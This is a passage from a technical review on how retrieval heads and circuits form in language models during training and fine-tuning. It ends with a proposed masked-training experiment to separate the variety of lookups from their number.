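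The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions that require three linked facts. F1 measures how closely the answers match the correct ones. The last two columns compare the retrieval heads after each kind of training with the 129 that the researchers found after training on real data. They counted any head with a retrieval score above zero, a much looser threshold than the usual 0.1.

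| Training data | F1 on real questions | Retrieval heads | Share also found with real data | Share of the 129 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.45 | 129 | All | All |
| Real names, repeated filler | 0.41 | 112 | 76% | 66% |
| Real names, generated paragraphs | 0.37 | 94 | 81% | 59% |
| Codes, repeated filler | 0.34 | 74 | 82% | 47% |
| Dictionaries only | 0.32 | 100 | 87% | 67% |
| Codes, generated paragraphs | 0.29 | 67 | 87% | 45% |

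Before this training, the model scored 0.22. Two unrelated sets of heads would overlap far less, because 129 is only about 13% of the model's 1,024 heads. We would expect this overlap if both kinds of training had used heads that pretraining had already prepared. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models largely keep their base models' retrieval scores, which supports this reading. But Zhao and colleagues don't compare the lists with the model's retrieval heads before the training, so we can't tell from the overlap alone how many of the listed heads were already retrieval heads.

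Models with more overlap generally performed better. The rank correlation between F1 and the share of the real-data heads found was 0.75 on these questions. This figure seems to include the model trained on real data, which overlaps completely with itself. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.6. On a task that required citing the right documents, the correlation was 1.0, with all five artificial datasets in the same order on both measures. On questions that required only one fact, it was 0.22. The relationship was weaker for Mistral-7B-Instruct on all three tasks.

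Having the right retrieval heads wasn't enough for good performance. The model trained on the dictionaries had about the same share of the real-data model's retrieval heads as the model trained on the best artificial dataset, but its F1 was much lower. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues copied head outputs from the model trained on real data into the models trained on artificial data.

On the single-fact questions, copying the outputs of 71 shared heads raised the dictionary-trained model's F1 from 0.48 to 0.73. Copying the same number of heads found only with real data lowered it to 0.43, and copying random heads raised it only to 0.50. The dictionary-trained model therefore had many of the right heads, but they passed on less useful information than in the model trained on real data. The researchers suggest that these heads may have received different inputs from earlier layers. For one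 artificial dataset, however, random heads helped more than shared ones, and for some of the best datasets, copying shared heads made the model worse.

### Training against a model without its retrieval heads

Ma and Okazaki used retrieval heads to create the training signal itself. Their method, RetMask, has a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled. It then trains the model to prefer the normal answer, using direct preference optimisation. For a request $x$, a normal answer $y_w$ and an answer $y_l$ from the disabled model, the loss is

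$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, and $\beta$ controls how far $\pi$ may move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss falls as $\pi$ makes normal answers more likely than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and answers produced without retrieval heads less likely, with no need for anyone to label them.

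The table gives average scores on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, at the longest length for each model. The last column shows a control in which the rejected answers came from a model with the same number of other heads disabled.

| Model | Before | After RetMask | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.73 | 45.62 | 45.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 25.00 | 25.59 | 23.18 |
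| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 35.07 | 35.54 | 34.34 |

Llama gained the most, but about a third of its improvement also appeared in the control. For Qwen at this length, choosing retrieval heads to disable made almost no difference, and a control that disabled heads entirely at random did slightly better than RetMask. Llama improved most at citing sources, from 3.09 to 5.25, and at ranking passages by relevance, from 13.73 to 18.16. The training requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the model improved on very long texts without training on them. The short answers evidently depended on retrieval enough to provide a useful training signal.

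Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the retrieval. In Llama, disabling those heads makes the answers much worse, which creates a strong contrast with its normal answers. In the other models, retrieval is spread across more heads, so the remaining heads can compensate. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only four models, and the scores for Olmo-3-7B-Think aren't comparable because it reasons before answering. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also has widely spread retrieval scores, yet it gained 1.78 points on texts of 8,000 tokens, while Qwen gained only 0.57.

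In Llama, the average retrieval score rose by 0.051 for the 40 heads that RetMask had disabled and by 0.001 for the rest. The researchers had chosen these 40 for their high scores, so chance variation alone would have tended to make their scores fall when measured again. RetMask therefore strengthened heads that were already good at retrieval.

### What would count as a new circuit?

A model can sometimes improve at retrieval without a new circuit or any training. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reason before answering, its average accuracy on their list questions rose from 63% to 94% with no change to its weights. Fine-tuning could similarly make a model use an ability it already has. But the increases in Llama's retrieval scores are evidence that fine-tuning can also strengthen retrieval mechanisms, as is GPT-2 XL's greater attention to matching characters after training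 on backward copying.

To show that fine-tuning created a mechanism, researchers would have to test the same components before and after it. Disabling them should have no effect on the task in the base model, even with prompts that bring out whatever ability the model has, but should make the fine-tuned model fail. Researchers would also have to show that no other heads did the same job before fine-tuning, because a circuit can keep its function while its members change. The roughly 100 additional heads in the arithmetic models are an uncertain case. They carry out an existing method, but they might be new to it or might have contributed too weakly in Llama-7B for the first search to include them.

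Measuring the total effect of fine-tuning can't settle this. *TuCo* (2025) treats a fine-tuned model as the original circuits plus new ones, and defines the contribution of fine-tuning at each layer as

$$f^{\text{FT}}(x)-f^{\text{PT}}(x)$$

where $f^{\text{FT}}$ and $f^{\text{PT}}$ are the outputs of the fine-tuned and pretrained layers for the same input. If fine-tuning merely doubled an existing head's output, this difference would equal the head's original output and look the same as the addition of a new head.

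The best evidence for larger changes comes from tasks that base models do badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies mostly found that fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms because they chose tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and related problems, and looked for the circuit behind each task at successive checkpoints. Most of the circuit's components stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises existing parts into new circuits.

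Part of this difference may come from the method, which keeps the 5% of connections with the highest scores. A small change in scores can replace one connection with another while both components remain in the circuit. The tasks also require more calculation than retrieval. Still, if the same happened with retrieval, checking only which heads are present would miss it. An anti-induction circuit made by connecting existing duplicate-token and previous-token heads, for example, would have new connections even though every head in it came from pretraining.

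## What experiment would test the claim properly?

Testing the variety hypothesis requires changing the kinds of lookup in natural text while keeping the number of lookups fixed. Researchers have used six main designs to study where retrieval mechanisms come from, but none of the existing experiments does this.

| Design | What it can establish | Main confound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkpoints | The order in which heads and abilities appear | Other changes at the same point in training | Low if the developer has published the checkpoints |
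| Changing the training text | That a feature of the text affects whether a mechanism forms | Removing one feature usually changes others, such as topic or style | One training run for each version of the text |
| Masking the training reward | That rewarding certain predictions matters, with the text unchanged | The predictions that still count may penalise the behaviour | One training run for each mask, plus a random control |
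| Tracing heads to documents | Which documents do most to strengthen a head | The scores are approximate and miss indirect effects | Scoring every candidate document, then retraining as a check |
| Synthetic corpora | That a feature is enough to produce a mechanism | Real text may not have the feature in the same form | Low, because small models are enough |
| Transplanting circuits | That a circuit is enough to provide a benefit | The copied weights may contain other information | Low for small models, once someone has mapped the circuit |

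The computing time varies widely. Fittschen and colleagues used about 250 GPU-hours for their whole study of models with 127 million parameters. Şahin and colleagues used about 3,030 GPU-hours, on different hardware, just for supplementary runs with billion-parameter models.

Tracing a head to the training documents behind it depends on influence scores, which can be wrong. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested such scores in cases where they knew the answer. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical feature or fact from the training data, and trained a second model without them. They then took the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, and checked whether the scores pointed to the removed sentences.

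For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores had the feature. The best result was only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the sentences without the feature were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Influence scores are useful for finding candidate texts, but retraining is needed to test whether those texts matter.

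### Weaknesses that many of the studies share

A training run is a single observation, however many prompts researchers test the model on afterwards. The main HAPAX results, the late rise in OLMo-2's retrieval heads and the influence tests each come from one random seed or one training run.

The length of training can also change the result. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), models trained on more diverse text began with lower accuracy and later overtook the others. After about 3,000 steps, an intermediate level of diversity was best.

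Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a similar effect of time. They trained small transformers to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens, such as ABA or ABB, after one example. To see whether a model represented the pattern itself, they replaced its internal marker for one pattern with the marker for the other. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, this switched the answer 5% of the time in models trained on two rules and 95% of the time in models trained on ten.

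This gives some support to the variety hypothesis, although every rule belonged to the same artificial task. Li and Webb took these measurements when each model first reached 95% accuracy. With much more training, the models with small vocabularies also developed the mechanism. Variety may therefore have affected how soon the mechanism formed rather than whether it could form.

Circuits are another source of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that a connection's measured effect varied widely between similar prompts, and that small changes in the prompts or settings produced very different circuits. Circuits still contain some information. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one model and one task, circuits found with different reasonable settings had an instability score of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random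 circuits of the same size.

Two circuits can also look different but do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying common or rare tokens in five Pythia models. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found with rare tokens generally also helped copy common tokens, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To show that two mechanisms differ, researchers need to test each circuit on the other's task.

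### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below is meant to separate the variety of lookups from their number. It adapts a method from grammar research called controlled rearing or filtered-corpus training, in which researchers remove a construction from the training text and see what a new model can still learn. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) describes this method as an established way to study how input shapes learning.

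Researchers would begin by tagging six kinds of lookup in a natural corpus: repeated phrases, variables in code, answers to questions, chains of lookups, list entries and references to people. They could measure the value of each lookup with an existing model, by comparing its predictions with and without the earlier statement (the source):

$$v_t=\log p(x_t\mid\text{full text})-\log p(x_t\mid\text{text without the source})$$

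They would hold out list entries and references to people for testing, so these would never count toward the loss in any version of the training. All the models trained on natural text would read the same documents. These versions, or arms, would differ only in which of the other predictions counted. If the rarest of the four remaining kinds occurred 2 million times, the arms could be:

| Arm | Lookups that count toward the loss |
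|---|---|
| All kinds | 500,000 of each of the four kinds |
| One kind (four versions) | 2 million of that kind |
| No kinds | None |
| Random masking | Most of those in the four kinds, because the mask ignores kind |
| Synthetic retrieval | Lists of keys and values, with the same total number of tokens |

The all-kinds and one-kind arms would have the same number of rewarded lookups, so comparing them would show the effect of variety. The random arm would mask as many tokens as the all-kinds arm but reward far more lookups, so comparing those two would give a rough idea of the effect of the number of lookups.

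The lookups in each arm should also match in distance, usefulness and number of different answers. Otherwise a one-kind arm might do badly just because its lookups were less useful or always had the same few answers. Li and Webb's results suggest this could matter a lot. With two rules in both cases, their intervention switched the answer 5% of the time when the vocabulary had 100 tokens and nearly 100% of the time when it had 500.

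Unlike HAPAX's mask, the mask in this experiment should not discourage copying. If a text introduces Tim Rice and then mentions "Tim" five more times, three of them followed by "Rice", the mask should cover the next word all five times, whether or not it is "Rice". For common words such as "the", this rule would remove most of the training signal, so researchers would need a cut-off. The cut-off would leave a small reward for copying common phrases in every arm that uses natural text.

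### What to measure

The main test would measure how well the models perform the held-out kinds of lookup. Researchers could change "Mrs Patel" to "Mr Patel" early in a report and check whether "she" becomes less likely later. They should record the change in log probability as well as accuracy, because a small model may use the title without ranking the right word first. Models in the synthetic arm would not have learned English, so every model would need the same short final phase of training on ordinary text, with all tagged lookups masked.

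Researchers would score the attention heads with two detectors, the prefix-matching score and the query-focused score, because different tests pick out different heads. They would then disable the highest-scoring heads and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

Each arm would need several seeds. With five per arm, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between arms only if that difference is about twice the standard deviation between seeds. The researchers should also test the models at several points in training, in case the all-kinds arm learns more slowly.

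The experiment is feasible at this scale. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model with 127 million parameters on about 141 million tokens in roughly 40 minutes on one GPU. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take about 12 hours. Eight versions with five seeds each would take about 480 GPU-hours, not counting tagging and testing.

### What each view predicts

| Measure | Variety | Repetition | Architecture |
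|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out lookups | The all-kinds arm beats the best one-kind arm | The repeated-phrase arm does at least as well as the all-kinds arm | All arms that reward lookups do about equally well |
| Induction heads | May be no stronger in the all-kinds arm | Strongest in the repeated-phrase arm, which has four times as many repeated phrases as the all-kinds arm | Similar in all arms that reward lookups |
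| Disabling the top heads | In the all-kinds arm, the same heads matter for several kinds of lookup | Induction heads matter most, whatever the kind | The pattern depends more on the architecture than on the arm |

The all-kinds arm should be compared with the best one-kind arm, because an advantage over the average one-kind arm might come from including one especially useful kind. To avoid choosing a winner by luck, researchers should pick the best one-kind arm using some of the seeds and make the comparison using the remaining seeds.

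The table states a moderate version of the architecture view because earlier experiments have already ruled out the idea that any text will produce induction heads in a transformer. Testing it would require repeating at least the all-kinds and repeated-phrase arms with a second architecture. Counting heads would not be enough, because when Tokui and colleagues gave their models fewer but wider heads, the number of retrieval heads stayed roughly the same, so their share of all heads rose.

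Li and Webb's results count against a strong architecture view. The mechanism also formed in transformers with modified attention, and even in networks made only of MLPs. However, the test problems were only a few tokens long. An MLP that receives all the tokens at once can compare them without attention, but this would be much harder with thousands of tokens.

### Tagging lookups that repeat nothing

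The value $v_t$ can reveal links that exact matching can't find, such as the one between "she" and "Mrs Patel", without a rule for each one. However, it will miss any lookup the existing model can't do, and it will include places where the earlier sentence only helps by establishing the topic. A second model would have to sort the results by kind, and people would have to check a sample.

Research on data filtering suggests handling the errors by removing too much rather than too little. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained classifiers to label individual tokens as medical, so that models would not learn from them. Even a poor classifier could be highly effective with a lower threshold, which caught more medical tokens but also removed more non-medical ones. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also accepts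 false positives when removing grammatical constructions, and then adds a manual check.

The right threshold for tagging retrieval depends on how the tag is used. Masking too many tokens is fairly safe, since randomly ignoring nearly a third of tokens barely affected copying in the HAPAX control. But an arm meant to reward one kind of lookup must not reward any others, so researchers could reward only lookups with confident tags and mask the doubtful ones in every arm. Lookups will probably still be harder to tag than medical words, because a lookup depends on the relation between two places in the text.

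The held-out kinds also need clear boundaries. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tests whether models can learn "let alone" from text that doesn't contain it. Some versions of the training text also leave out related constructions, such as "much less" and "never mind". Similarly, to hold out references to people, the mask would have to cover pronouns that refer back to first names as well as those that refer back to titles.

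### Lookups that survive the mask

Even a careful mask will miss some lookups, such as repeated names that the tokenizer encodes differently. Masking similar tokens as well, as in the stricter version of HAPAX, would remove too much of the training signal.

The no-kinds arm can show how much got through the mask. If its models still benefit from the source on the four kinds the mask was supposed to cover, either the mask has failed or the models have generalised from something else. The researchers would have to inspect the remaining examples to find out which.

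A small amount of matching may not come from training. Şahin and colleagues gave an untrained network a trained model's early-layer output, which included information about previous tokens. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The no-kinds arm should therefore be compared with an untrained network given this information, rather than with a score of zero.

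Masking could also make a model worse at everything, and a model might then fail the retrieval tests only because its grammar is poor. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) checks whether an edited corpus has damaged unrelated abilities, and the same check would help here.

### Heads that compensate

An experiment that disables a few heads can underestimate how much a model depends on retrieval. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As it did, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it.

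*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes some of this apparent repair to heads that already oppose the answer in the intact model. These heads oppose it less when the heads they counteract are removed. Replacing a head's output with zero also changes it by a different amount than replacing it with an average, so two ablations of the same head may not be equally strong.

Backup heads are hard to find with single ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests a method for finding eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one scored 0.60 at separating the backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94.

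Researchers should first remove the main retrieval heads, then search for backup heads and remove those too, repeating until retrieval fails. They should run this procedure twice, once replacing each removed head's output with zero and once replacing it with its average. They could then compare the arms of the experiment by how many heads they had to remove, which would help distinguish a model with little retrieval from one that spreads it over many heads.

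Researchers could also check whether a circuit found with one kind of lookup works on another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so each kind of lookup would need several templates. Otherwise, a difference in wording could be mistaken for a difference in retrieval.

### Would the results apply to larger models?

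Some findings about induction heads carry over between small models. Chen, Luo and Pan generated text from their smallest model's influential examples, and it raised the largest model's induction score by 9.8%. Text based on the largest model's own examples raised the score by 2.6%.

However, the effect of a mask can change with model size. On abstractive tasks in their standard form, the HAPAX model scored slightly below the normal model at 1 billion parameters. At 2.8 billion, it scored 25.2%, compared with 23.0% for the normal model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, their filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation. Experiments on small models could therefore understate the effect of removing a kind of lookup. Larger models may also learn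 more from the few examples that a mask misses.

The more immediate problem is that a model with 100 million parameters may be unable to follow chains or answer questions under any conditions. Researchers should run a pilot with random masking to find which kinds of retrieval small models can learn, and drop the rest from the experiment.

If variety made a difference at this size, researchers could repeat only the all-kinds and best one-kind arms at 1 billion parameters. With 20 tokens per parameter, each run would need about 60 times as much computation, or roughly 740 GPU-hours. Three seeds of each arm would take about 4,400 GPU-hours.
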